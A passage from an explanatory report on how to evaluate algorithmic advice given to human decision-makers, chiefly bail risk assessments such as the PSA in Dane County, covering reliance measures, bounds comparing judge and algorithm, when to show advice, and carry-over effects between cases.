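In Utah, where nearly all the PSA's influence was towards leniency, releases rose by about 5 percentage points and new crimes by 0.8 percentage points. So for every 100 people whom judges released because of the PSA, about 15 more committed a new crime than would have done so on bail. This estimate is rough at best, because chance variation in the crime figures alone makes anything from 10 fewer to 40 more plausible.

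The ratio applies only to defendants for whom the advice changed the judge's decision, not to those whom the judge would release, or refuse to release, whatever the PSA recommended. But the first group is the one that matters for deciding what an algorithm should recommend.

### Recording a first decision

Withholding advice at random lets researchers compare how often people make each decision with and without it, but doesn't show which individual decisions the advice changed. To find out, researchers can ask each person for a decision, then show them the advice and ask for a final decision. Because both answers come from the same person in the same case, researchers can see every switch.

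Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. People's own judgement differed from the algorithm's in about a third of cases, and they switched to its answer in about 29 per cent of those. They adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

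Asking people for a first answer, as this method does, may change their final one. They may defend the answer they have already given, which would make the advice look less influential than it is in ordinary use. They may also think harder than they would if they saw the advice from the start. A court that adopted the tool without asking for a first answer could then get different results from the trial.

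Fogliato and colleagues directly tested the effect of having people answer before they see the advice. They asked laypeople to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They found that people who answered first followed the algorithm at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at telling when the algorithm was more likely to be right than they were.

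Asking for a first answer also creates a record of how often someone changes their answer after seeing the advice, and people care who sees that record. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an algorithm's recommendation and could then switch. A personnel specialist evaluated the workers, and the best 30 per cent would be invited back at double pay. In the control group the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy, but in another group they also saw how often the worker had switched.

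Workers whose switching was visible adopted the recommendation in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent in the control group. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They had been told that the specialist would judge them on expected accuracy alone, but it was reasonable to worry that switching would count against them. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate others, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. A judge who enters a first decision on a court computer may have the same worry, so a trial that uses this method should keep the first answers private. It should also include a group that sees the advice immediately, to measure the effect of asking for a first answer.

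### Varying the advice itself

To learn what someone would do after each possible recommendation, researchers have to vary what the algorithm recommends in similar cases. McLaughlin and Spiess did this in an online game in which 1,083 participants each made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithms used only the applicant's personality type. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive advice from one of four algorithms or no advice. For one personality type, two algorithms recommended hiring and two recommended against it, so the experiment covered all three columns of the table of response types.

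Participants knew that all the engineers were good and mostly ignored advice against hiring them. They followed such advice more often for roles that were less informative about the candidate. Participants went against 20 to 28 per cent of recommendations, depending on the algorithm. The group that did so least often was also the least accurate of the four advised groups, with 76 per cent of decisions correct, compared with 79 to 82 per cent in the others. A low override rate is therefore a poor sign of success, although this result does not show that going against advice raises accuracy, because the algorithms gave different advice.

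The method's main difficulty is that people's response to a recommendation depends on what else the algorithm recommends. A recommendation to hire is much less informative from an algorithm that recommends everyone than from one that recommends few people. To combine results from several algorithms, McLaughlin and Spiess must assume that a person's response to a recommendation does not depend on which algorithm made it. This seems doubtful in their own experiment, where participants saw an explanation of the rule behind the advice. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong.

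A court could randomise between two reasonable rules instead of giving judges random recommendations, which would be indefensible. For example, one rule could recommend bail for scores of 4 and above, and the other for scores of 5 and above. The advice would then differ only for people with a score of 4, about whom the court is presumably unsure.

### Facts without a recommendation

Advice usually combines information with a suggestion about what to do. Experiments can separate the two by showing some people only the information. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to five versions of a word puzzle in which they judged whether 16 words contained a given theme. One group worked alone, three received a recommendation in some form, and one could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time.

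Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of error did. Benk and Miller estimated each person's criterion, a measure of how much evidence they needed before they accepted that the theme was present. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a plain recommendation than for people working alone, and 0.09 lower for those who saw only the evidence. Each figure has a standard error of 0.06, so only the first differs clearly from zero. The gap between the two figures is too small, relative to their standard errors, to show that evidence alone has a different effect from a recommendation.

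In court, a shift of this kind would make a judge stricter. Even if the error rate stayed the same, the judge's decisions could be better or worse, depending on the loss ratio.

This design can mislead if people turn the information into a recommendation themselves. A judge who sees a score of 6 out of 6 can easily guess what the algorithm's designers would advise. People also take longer when they have to explore the evidence. Benk and Miller's participants spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle when they had only the evidence, compared with 28.9 seconds when they had a plain recommendation. Any difference in their decisions may partly reflect the extra time.

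Kentucky judges already had a risk level for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 50 per cent in the low and moderate groups.

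The policy also told judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimated they had already been doing in about 80 per cent of cases. Albright used this estimate to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of considering the levels. For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score. The state did not randomise the recommendation, so the result holds only if nothing else changed for one group and not the other.

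### Was it right to override?

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is correct and going against it, or overriding it, when it is not. This definition can make people look more discerning when they are only following advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with four interfaces, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 per cent with the simplest to 66.9 per cent with the richest. But participants had only followed the advice more often, and were no better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

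In the same experiment, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This ratio depends partly on how often the algorithm is right, so any evaluation of overrides has to allow for that. If the algorithm is right in three-quarters of cases, someone who overrides it at random introduces three errors for each one corrected.

Guo and colleagues propose a definition that separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define reliance only for cases in which the person and the algorithm disagree:

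reliance = Pr(final decision matches the algorithm | the person's own decision differs from it)

Reliance is how often a person switches to the advice in cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Guo and colleagues assume that researchers have recorded a first decision, but a trial that withholds advice at random can estimate the same average if the advice never pushes anyone towards the opposite decision (monotonicity). The Dane County commissioner would have disagreed with the PSA in 30.1 per cent of cases, and seeing the printout changed his decision in 5.6 per cent of cases, so his reliance was 5.6 / 30.1, or about 19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 31 per cent).

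To assess whether people rely too much or too little on advice, Guo and colleagues compare them with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between their own answer and the algorithm's. In the earlier example of 100 hearings, a judge alone would be right in 75, the algorithm would be right in 80, and the two disagree in 25. Suppose that in 15 of these disagreements the arrestee has a long record elsewhere, and the algorithm is right in 12. In the other 10, the judge has learned something at the hearing, and the algorithm is right in only 3.

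The ideal decision-maker follows the algorithm in the first 15 hearings and the judge in the other 10, which gives 84 correct decisions and a reliance of 60 per cent. Suppose that the real judge follows the algorithm in only 10 of the 25. With that many switches, the best possible result is 81, if all 10 come from the first group. But the judge switches in 6 hearings from the first group and 4 from the second, and on average gets 77 right. Of the 7 lost decisions, 3 are due to following the algorithm too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 4 are due to following it in the wrong hearings, which they call discrimination loss. (They divide both by the 4 extra correct decisions that the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the algorithm.)

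Following advice too often and misjudging which advice to follow need different remedies. In an experiment with law school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the algorithm too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow it too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, and telling people to trust it less would not have fixed that.

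Ideal performance is hard to calculate when every case is unique, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's perfect fit to past cases doesn't show what anyone could have known at the time. It is easier to compare people's overrides with random ones. In Berger and colleagues' data, the algorithm was right in about 62 per cent of disagreements, so random overrides would have been wrong at that rate. People's actual overrides were wrong about 57 per cent of the time, which suggests they had some ability to spot bad advice, but not much.

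Each of these calculations requires knowing the right answer, which selective labels hide in a court. When he had the printout, the Dane County commissioner released 162 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and their later conduct shows which of those overrides ended in harm. He also set bail for 70 people for whom the PSA recommended release, and nobody knows how many of them needed bail.

Nor does a bad outcome prove that an override was a bad decision. If p is the chance that a person will do harm when released, releasing them has the lower expected loss whenever

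p < ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

where ℓ is the loss ratio. With ℓ at 1, it is right to release someone with a 30 per cent risk, even against advice, although three in ten such releases will end badly. Reviewers should therefore judge overrides in groups, by comparing the rate of harm with this threshold.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for evaluating bail overrides despite the missing outcomes, using differences in leniency between judges who receive similar cases. They found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. This is strong evidence that those judges' overrides were poor, but it doesn't show that the advice was useless to them, since they might have made even worse decisions without it.

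### When advice changes what the judge wants

Advice can change what people stand to lose from a decision, as well as what they know about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who suffers an extra loss when a mistake goes against the recommendation. For example, if a judge releases someone despite a recommendation to require bail, and that person then commits a crime, the judge faces criticism or an audit that the same mistake would not have brought without the recommendation.

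Let b be this extra loss, measured in units of one harmful release. The judge now releases someone only if

p ≤ ℓ / (1 + ℓ + b)

With ℓ and b both equal to 1, the threshold falls from one half to one third. A judge who puts the risk at 40 per cent after considering everything, including the recommendation, would release the person if only the consequences for the public and the arrestee mattered, but fear of blame makes the judge set bail. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such judges follow advice too much, so their decisions reflect less of what they alone know about the case. A recommendation to release can instead push judges towards release if they expect criticism for ignoring it, though this is less likely because needless bail so rarely comes to light.

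The Kentucky results suggest that advice can also protect a judge from blame, because if a released person offends, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. Albright argues that this protection explains why judges became more lenient, since they already knew the risk levels and a recommendation that only conveyed those levels would have changed nothing. The data fit this explanation but do not establish it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the state had announced what it wanted, rather than to avoid blame.

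A trial that withholds the whole printout measures the effects of information and blame together. To separate them, researchers have to vary who will see the decision while keeping the advice the same. Elections roughly do this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little. Almog notes that an election raises both public scrutiny and what a judge stands to lose, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

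Almog's own experiment varied only what the evaluator could see, and visibility made people follow advice less. The two results are compatible, because the judges risked blame for a release that went wrong, while the freelance workers feared that switching would show a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Visibility can therefore raise or lower compliance. A court that plans to publish its judges' override rates should also publish them during the trial. Otherwise the trial will measure how judges respond to advice when their override rates are not published.

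## Would the algorithm have done better alone, and when should its advice be shown?

If judges make poor use of good advice, a court might do better to let the algorithm decide. A trial could test this with a third group of cases, in which the recommendation takes effect without a judge. In Dane County, the algorithm alone would have set bail for this group. Hardly any trial has such a group, because the law or caution usually requires a person to make the final decision.

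The county did store the PSA's recommendation in every case, however, so researchers know what the algorithm would have decided, but not how some of those decisions would have turned out. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial data still limit how much better or worse the algorithm could be than the judge. Economists and statisticians call this partial identification because the data give a range for the answer instead of a single number.

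### Bounds from a small table

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements affect the comparison. If the judge releases someone for whom the algorithm recommends bail, the person's conduct shows which of them was right. If the judge sets bail for someone the algorithm would have released, nobody observes Y(0), the person's conduct if released.

In an invented trial with 100 arrestees in each group, the algorithm recommends release for 60 people and bail for 40:

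| | Algorithm recommends release (60) | Algorithm recommends bail (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice: released, no crime | 40 | 16 |
| Judge without advice: released, crime | 8 | 8 |
| Judge without advice: bail | 12 | 16 |
| Judge with advice: released, no crime | 43 | 12 |
| Judge with advice: released, crime | 11 | 6 |
| Judge with advice: bail | 6 | 22 |

Without advice, the judge released 24 people for whom the algorithm recommends bail. Of these, 16 stayed out of trouble and 8 did not, so the algorithm would have made 8 more errors than the judge. The judge also set bail for 12 people whom the algorithm would have released. If u of these 12 would have committed a crime, the algorithm would have made u errors and the judge made 12 − u. Altogether the algorithm makes

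8 + u − (12 − u) = 2u − 4

more errors than the judge alone. Since u could be anything from 0 to 12, the result lies between 4 fewer errors and 20 more, and the question stays open.

The group with advice shows whether the algorithm would have done better alone. In each group, the algorithm recommends release for 60 people. Because assignment was random, these 60 include the same number of would-be offenders in both groups, apart from chance. With advice, the judge released 54 of the 60, of whom 11 committed a crime. Any of the other 6 might also have done so if released, so the number of would-be offenders is between 11 and 17. Without advice, 8 would-be offenders were among the people released, which leaves between 3 and 9 among the 12 given bail. The algorithm alone would therefore have made between 2 and 14 more errors than the judge alone.

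The advice helped here because it led the judge to release people who would otherwise have been given bail, which showed how they behave when released. In other data, the group without advice may be more informative. Analysts can also calculate the limits separately for each set of people with similar records, use the group (with or without advice) that narrows each limit more, and average the results.

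In general, the distance between the limits is

(1 + ℓ) × (share recommended for release − share known to offend − share known not to)

where ℓ is the loss ratio and the last two terms refer to people recommended for release, each taken from the group in which it is larger. In the example, with ℓ at 1, this is 2 × (60 − 11 − 43) = 12 per 100. The limits are close together when the judge releases most of the people whom the algorithm would release. In Dane County, the group without printouts gives a range about 19 percentage points wide for the error rate, and the other group narrows it to 15 or less, before allowing for chance.

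Whether the judge or the algorithm does better can depend on the loss ratio, ℓ. In the invented trial, the algorithm's risk minus the judge's is between 7ℓ − 5 and 13ℓ + 1 per 100 cases. The judge is certainly better when ℓ is above 5/7. Below that, either could be better, and the algorithm is never certain to be better at any ratio.

### The PSA on its own

The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of the Dane County cases, while the commissioner, deciding without it, set bail in 25 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives (needless bail) than the commissioner. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

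The finding that following the PSA alone would have led to more needless bail than the commissioner's own decisions is fairly secure. Without the printout, the commissioner released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and set bail for 89 for whom it recommended release. Even if bail was needless for all 89, following the PSA would have led to more needless bail if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. That is very likely, because only a quarter of all arrestees in the data committed a new crime, although these 195 had higher scores than most.

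With new crimes as the outcome, the data favour the judge alone over the PSA alone once the loss ratio reaches 1.78, meaning that a needless demand for bail is 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the comparison is ambiguous, including for anyone who considers a new crime worse than a needless demand for bail (a ratio below 1). When the two errors are weighted equally, the data do not show whether the judge or the PSA makes fewer errors overall. The PSA's error rate was significantly higher only among non-white arrestees, so Ben-Michael and colleagues' description of PSA-alone decisions as less accurate than human ones is too strong for the sample as a whole.

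In the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was preferable at ratios of 1.63 or higher for missed court dates and only 0.35 or higher for new violent crimes. Only 5 per cent of arrestees committed a violent crime, so if the aim is to prevent violence, nearly all the bail that the PSA recommends is needless.

The data did not favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems. When the ratio is close to zero, only harmful releases count, so a stricter algorithm should have the advantage. But to prove that it does, researchers would have to know that, among the people the commissioner held and the algorithm would release, few would have offended if released. The bounds don't rule out that many would have.

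The result also depends on where Dane County set the line between release and bail. A framework that recommended bail only at higher scores would recommend needless bail less often. Researchers could test such a framework on the same data, because the method works for any rule whose decisions they can compute for every case.

Other algorithms may do better than the PSA. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Texas, summarises Kleinberg and colleagues' work in New York as showing that simple machine-learning models can predict missed court dates better than judges while reducing incarceration and racial disparities. Those models were trained on New York cases, whereas the PSA applies the same scoring rules everywhere. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to fill in the missing outcomes, which requires assumptions that the Dane County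 bounds avoid.

The bounds are of little use where judges are much stricter than the algorithm. In Utah, judges deciding without the PSA set bail when the algorithm recommended release in 53 per cent of all cases. The bounds on the difference in error rates, calculated from the overall counts, would be more than 90 percentage points apart. Imai and colleagues instead assume unconfoundedness, which gives a single estimate for the algorithm alone, but that estimate is only as reliable as the assumption.

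### An old language model as judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same bounds to test Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024. Their prompt told the model to act as a Dane County judge and weigh needless incarceration against the risks of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. For each arrestee, they gave the model the 12 facts used to calculate the PSA, and it had to answer 0 for release or 1 for bail and explain its answer.

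Llama 3 would have set substantially more needless bail than the commissioner, overall and in every subgroup by race and sex. As with the PSA, the differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The prompt also gave no loss ratio, only an instruction to set bail if the risks were "too high", so the model's strictness may reflect the threshold it chose more than its ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people. A stronger model with the same 12 facts would still lack what the commissioner learned at the hearing.

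Nobody seems to have repeated the bail test with a newer model, although doing so would need only the stored case files and no new trial. In the nearest later work, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and, unlike the judges, was not swayed by sympathy. But skill with precedent doesn't indicate how well a model would handle bail hearings, which mostly require predicting someone's behaviour.

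### When to show the advice

A court can show judges the advice in some cases and not others. Suppose that advice adds 1 error per 100 cases among people with low scores, who make up 80 per cent of arrestees, and prevents 5 per 100 among the 20 per cent with high scores. Showing it in every case prevents 0.2 errors per 100 cases overall (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1), while showing it only for people with high scores prevents 1 per 100.

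Analysts can use trial data to decide when to show advice, because random assignment lets them estimate how advice changes the risk for each kind of case. They choose the rule with the lowest average risk. If cases are split into many small categories, though, advice will seem to help in some of them by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore considered only simple rules based on the three PSA scores, in which a rise in any score could switch the rule between showing and withholding advice in only one direction.

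The best such rule shows the PSA only when the scores for missed court dates and new crimes are relatively high and the flag for violence is set. Compared with never showing it, this lowers the estimated error rate by one error per 100 cases, or about 19 decisions in the whole data set, all among the roughly 300 people with the flag. The true gain could easily be zero, especially as the researchers chose the rule because it did best in these data. The interim data cover only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so the remaining cases could provide a fair test of the rule.

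### When to follow it

A related rule would specify when the judge should follow the recommendation and when to decide without it. This rule is harder to learn because it requires comparing the judge with the algorithm alone, and the trial gives only bounds on that comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a cautious rule that follows the algorithm only where doing so would lower the risk even under the least favourable assumption about the unseen outcomes.

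They again find that the judge should follow the PSA only when the scores are high and the flag is set. In the worst case, this leads to 4 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the judge deciding alone.

The cautious approach is much more likely to support strict advice than lenient advice. Where the algorithm recommends bail for everyone with certain scores, as it presumably does for the highest, the judge can disagree only by releasing someone, and the outcome of each release is on record. If both kinds of error count as equally bad, the judge should follow the algorithm when more than half of the people released against its advice went on to commit a crime. Where the algorithm recommends release, the judge disagrees by imposing bail, and the cautious approach assumes the worst case, in which many of those people would have offended if released.

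Either kind of rule could also change how a judge reads the advice. In Dane County, a missing printout meant only that the case number was odd. If the county printed the PSA only for people with high scores, a judge would take the printout itself as a warning and its absence as reassurance. A court considering such a rule should test it in a new trial rather than rely on estimates from the old one.

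### Advice for the cases people find hard

McLaughlin and Spiess use an online hiring game to test whether an algorithm helps more if it concentrates on decisions that people are likely to get wrong.

In the game, participants judged 25 fictional applicants by the role each one wanted, while the algorithms used only a personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of those in communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would decide 76 per cent of cases correctly. Participants saw a chart of how role, type and quality were related, but didn't learn whether their decisions were right. They earned $2.04, plus $2 if one decision picked at random was correct.

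Of the 1,675 people who started, about 35 per cent failed a test on the rules and could not continue. The researchers randomly assigned the others to work alone (about 120 people) or with one of four algorithms (about 240 each):

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
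| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary Triage | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

The Predictive algorithm gives the best advice for someone who will always follow it. The Complementary algorithm leaves out engineers, on the assumption that people will hire them anyway, and gives the best advice for everyone else. Triage gives no advice where the participant's knowledge of the role should be a better guide, and Complementary Triage combines the last two approaches.

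The two algorithms give opposite advice on type E applicants. Three of the five are good, so the Predictive algorithm recommends hiring them all. Both engineers among them are good, but only one of the other three is. The Complementary algorithm therefore recommends against hiring type E applicants, and participants who know that engineers are good can override that advice for the engineers.

A participant who always followed the Complementary algorithm would get 18 of the 25 applicants right, or 72 per cent, while one who always followed the Predictive algorithm would get 19. But participants were more accurate with the Complementary algorithm's advice, by more than 5 percentage points. With the Predictive algorithm, they did no better than the algorithm would have done alone. With each of the other three algorithms, they did significantly better than either people or the best algorithm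 working alone, which researchers call complementarity.

A perfectly rational participant would have done best with Complementary Triage, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants did about equally well with Complementary Triage and the simpler Complementary algorithm, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Without advice, participants decided erratically, tending to hire applicants for a role about as often as applicants for that role were good, although hiring everyone in sales and nobody in communications would have been more accurate. When an algorithm gives no advice, people make more of these decisions on their own.

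The results were clearer among participants who correctly answered all the questions about their algorithm. However, they answered these questions after being assigned an algorithm, and some algorithms were harder to understand than others, so randomisation no longer fully protects this comparison from selection bias.

An online game can show cleanly that advice designed for a person's blind spots can lead to better decisions than more accurate advice, because the researchers know the right answer for every applicant. But it can't show how large the benefit would be in court. McLaughlin and Spiess designed their game so that the algorithm had the most information where participants had the least, and they told participants exactly what information each side had. Judges don't have such a guide, and nobody knows in advance which arrestees correspond to the engineers in the game.

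### Learning from people's mistakes

An agency would have to discover people's blind spots from data. McLaughlin and Spiess propose using decisions that people made without advice. For each type of case, the algorithm should recommend approval if reversing people's refusals would improve results on average, recommend refusal if reversing their approvals would, and otherwise give no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this is the safest rule under two assumptions. The first is that people are at least as likely to accept advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. The second is that when people get no advice or ignore it, their decisions are on average no worse than before.

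How often the algorithm should show advice depends on how selective people are in accepting it. Using the decisions of participants who worked alone, the method produces the Predictive algorithm assuming people are moderately selective, and the Complementary algorithm assuming they are very selective. Those decisions cannot show which assumption is right, because those participants received no advice.

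Another approach, the Triage algorithm, uses the randomised groups to pick, for each personality type, the recommendation that went with the most correct decisions. If people's response to a recommendation did not depend on the rest of the algorithm, Triage should match or beat the Complementary algorithm's 81.6 per cent, because it takes the best result for each type. The group that used Triage scored 78.8 per cent. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, but the result suggests that people respond to an algorithm as a whole, so a rule pieced together from several algorithms needs its own trial.

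Selective labels are a further obstacle in court cases. The only recorded mistakes are decisions to release, so an algorithm that learned from those mistakes alone would have no basis for recommending release.

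## Does advice in one case change decisions in later cases?

The Dane County commissioner saw the PSA printout in about half of his cases and decided the others without it. The estimates so far assume that his decision in each case was unaffected by whether he had the printout in other cases. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. It fails if he learned the PSA's way of assessing risk from the printouts and applied it to cases without one. It also fails if he paid less attention to the printouts because half of his cases came without one.

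If the commissioner learned from the PSA, his decisions in the control group would no longer show how he would decide in a county that had never introduced it. If he paid less attention to the printout than he would if he always had it, his decisions in the treated group would be distorted too. A county considering the PSA wants to compare full use with no use, but a trial that mixes both in one person's caseload provides data on neither. Imai and colleagues analysed only each arrestee's first hearing, which stops the commissioner's memory of a person from affecting the results but doesn't stop changes in his habits from doing so.

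### Exposure, capacity and trust

Raji and Liu model a judge who has a default decision in every case and sometimes sees a recommendation that conflicts with it. The judge then follows the recommendation with a probability that depends on earlier cases.

In their exposure model, judges follow advice more often the more regularly they get it, because people prefer a consistent routine to one that changes from case to case. Suppose the probability of following conflicting advice is

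0.3 + 0.4 × share of past cases with advice

Suppose the probability that a judge follows a recommendation is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of cases that come with advice. In a trial that gives advice in half of cases, this probability is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If every case came with advice, it would be 0.7. If following every recommendation would raise the use of bail by 20 percentage points, the increase would be 10 points in the trial and 14 under full use, so the trial would measure only five-sevenths of the effect of full use. The error could be larger if the probability does not rise in a straight line with the share of cases that come with advice. For example, a judge who ignores advice until at least 60 per cent of cases come with it would show no effect in the trial.

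In the capacity model, judges become less responsive as they see more high-risk scores, perhaps because they can act on only so many warnings. For example, half of all scores might be high, and the probability that a judge responds to a high score might be 0.5 − 0.4 × the share of past cases in which the judge saw one. That probability would be 0.4 in the trial, where judges see scores in half of cases, and 0.3 under full use, where they see scores in every case. The trial would then overstate the effect by a third.

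In the low-trust model, people follow advice less after seeing it turn out wrong, so a half-and-half trial again overstates the effect of full use. This model fits doctors who soon find out that an alarm was false, but it fits bail hearings poorly because a judge seldom learns the outcome of one case before deciding the next, and never learns how someone kept in jail would have behaved if released.

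Raji and Liu applied these models to the Dane County data by dividing the real cases among imaginary judges. In one simulation, two judges each saw the PSA in half of their cases. In another, one judge saw it in every case and the other in none. The estimated effect on decisions differed between such arrangements by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, a group of only 154 cases, and hardly at all for white men. The estimated effect on whether decisions were correct typically differed by about a tenth as much.

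These simulations show what would happen if judges behaved as the models assume, but they do not test whether judges behave that way. Raji and Liu also had to use the commissioner's actual decision as the default in every case, even when the printout may have influenced him. They describe the exercise as an illustration.

### The Dane County test

Imai and colleagues tested directly for interference. The 1,891 hearings in their data took place on 274 dates, and they checked whether decisions on one date were related to how many printouts the commissioner had received on the previous date. They found no sign of interference, with a p-value of 0.71. Chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong as the one they observed 71 per cent of the time.

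The test could have missed a substantial effect. In simulations, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the odds of a stricter decision were at least about 2.7 times as high when every case on the previous date had a printout as when none did. An effect of that size would raise the use of bail from 25 per cent to about 48 per cent. Imai and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the result.

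The test also only measured whether decisions became stricter or more lenient overall. If recent printouts made the commissioner follow the PSA more closely, he would have become stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

Raji and Liu raise a more basic objection, that a test based on day-to-day variation cannot detect a habit that barely changes during the trial. In their models, the judge responds to the share of all past cases that came with advice, and in Dane County this share soon settled near one half. After 100 cases it would usually lie between 40 and 60 per cent, so in the worked example the probability of following advice would stay between 0.46 and 0.54.

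Raji and Liu found weak evidence of interference in the daily data. On days when a larger share of cases had printouts, the commissioner agreed with the PSA more often in those cases (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in the others (−0.18). This could be an artefact of counting days with no cases of one kind as zero agreement for that kind. Such counting would also explain why the average daily agreement rates are 4 to 5 percentage points below the rates for individual cases, but it would not readily explain why agreement on the following day showed a similar correlation (0.24). Raji and Liu consider the evidence far from conclusive.

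A better check would use the county's switch in January 2020 to printing the PSA in every case. If exposure matters as in the worked example, the commissioner should have followed conflicting advice more often after that. But the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted the courts within three months, which leaves little time for a clean comparison.

### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi replace the single effect of advice with four effects that take people's earlier experience into account. Let Q(h, z) be the average quality of a decision at a given point in the trial. Here h is 1 if the decision-maker had advice in every earlier case and 0 if they had it in none, and z is 1 if they have it in the present case and 0 if not. Then

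global effect = Q(1, 1) − Q(0, 0)

immediate effect = Q(0, 1) − Q(0, 0)

habituation effect = Q(1, 1) − Q(0, 1)

skilling effect = Q(1, 0) − Q(0, 0)

The global effect compares constant use with no use, which is what a court or hospital usually wants to know. The immediate effect is what advice does the first time someone sees it, and the habituation effect is what repeated use adds or takes away. Together they make up the global effect:

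global = immediate + habituation

The skilling effect is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it. A negative value means that the first group lost skill while they had the advice, and a positive value means that they learned from it.

Suppose a group of doctors makes this many correct decisions per 100 cases:

| | Without advice now | With advice now |
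|---|---|---|
| Never had advice before | 70 | 78 |
| Always had advice before | 66 | 75 |

The immediate effect is +8, habituation is −3, the global effect is +5 and the skilling effect is −4. In a half-and-half trial, the doctors have had advice in about half of their earlier cases. If that puts each figure halfway between the two rows, they get 76.5 right with advice and 68 without it, a difference of 8.5. That is 70 per cent larger than the global effect, and more than half of the excess is there because using the advice has made the doctors worse without it.

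If advice does harm at first but repeated use makes up for it, this suggests that people need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, they may have begun to accept it uncritically or to ignore it. Estimating the four effects does not show which of these has happened, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the decision-makers.

Few researchers have measured whether advice in one case changes decisions in later cases. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 trials, only 51 (19 per cent) examined whether the effect of advice changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice was removed, although every trial gave advice to at least one person more than once. The count is approximate because Elicit, an AI research tool, first classified the trials, and Wang then corrected its classification on this point for 36 of them.

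Randomising decision-makers does not always avoid the problem. In 65 of the 189 trials that randomised them, each person worked both with and without advice, as the residents did in McDonald's study of reminders. People who have the advice first may still be influenced by it when they later work without it.

### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some decision-makers always have advice, some never do, some start at randomly assigned times and others stop at randomly assigned times. With four periods, the smallest version needs eight people:

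| Person | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: always | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Ben: never | – | – | – | – |
| Cara: starts in 2 | – | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Dev: starts in 3 | – | – | Advice | Advice |
| Eve: starts in 4 | – | – | – | Advice |
| Finn: stops in 2 | Advice | – | – | – |
| Gita: stops in 3 | Advice | Advice | – | – |
| Hugo: stops in 4 | Advice | Advice | Advice | – |

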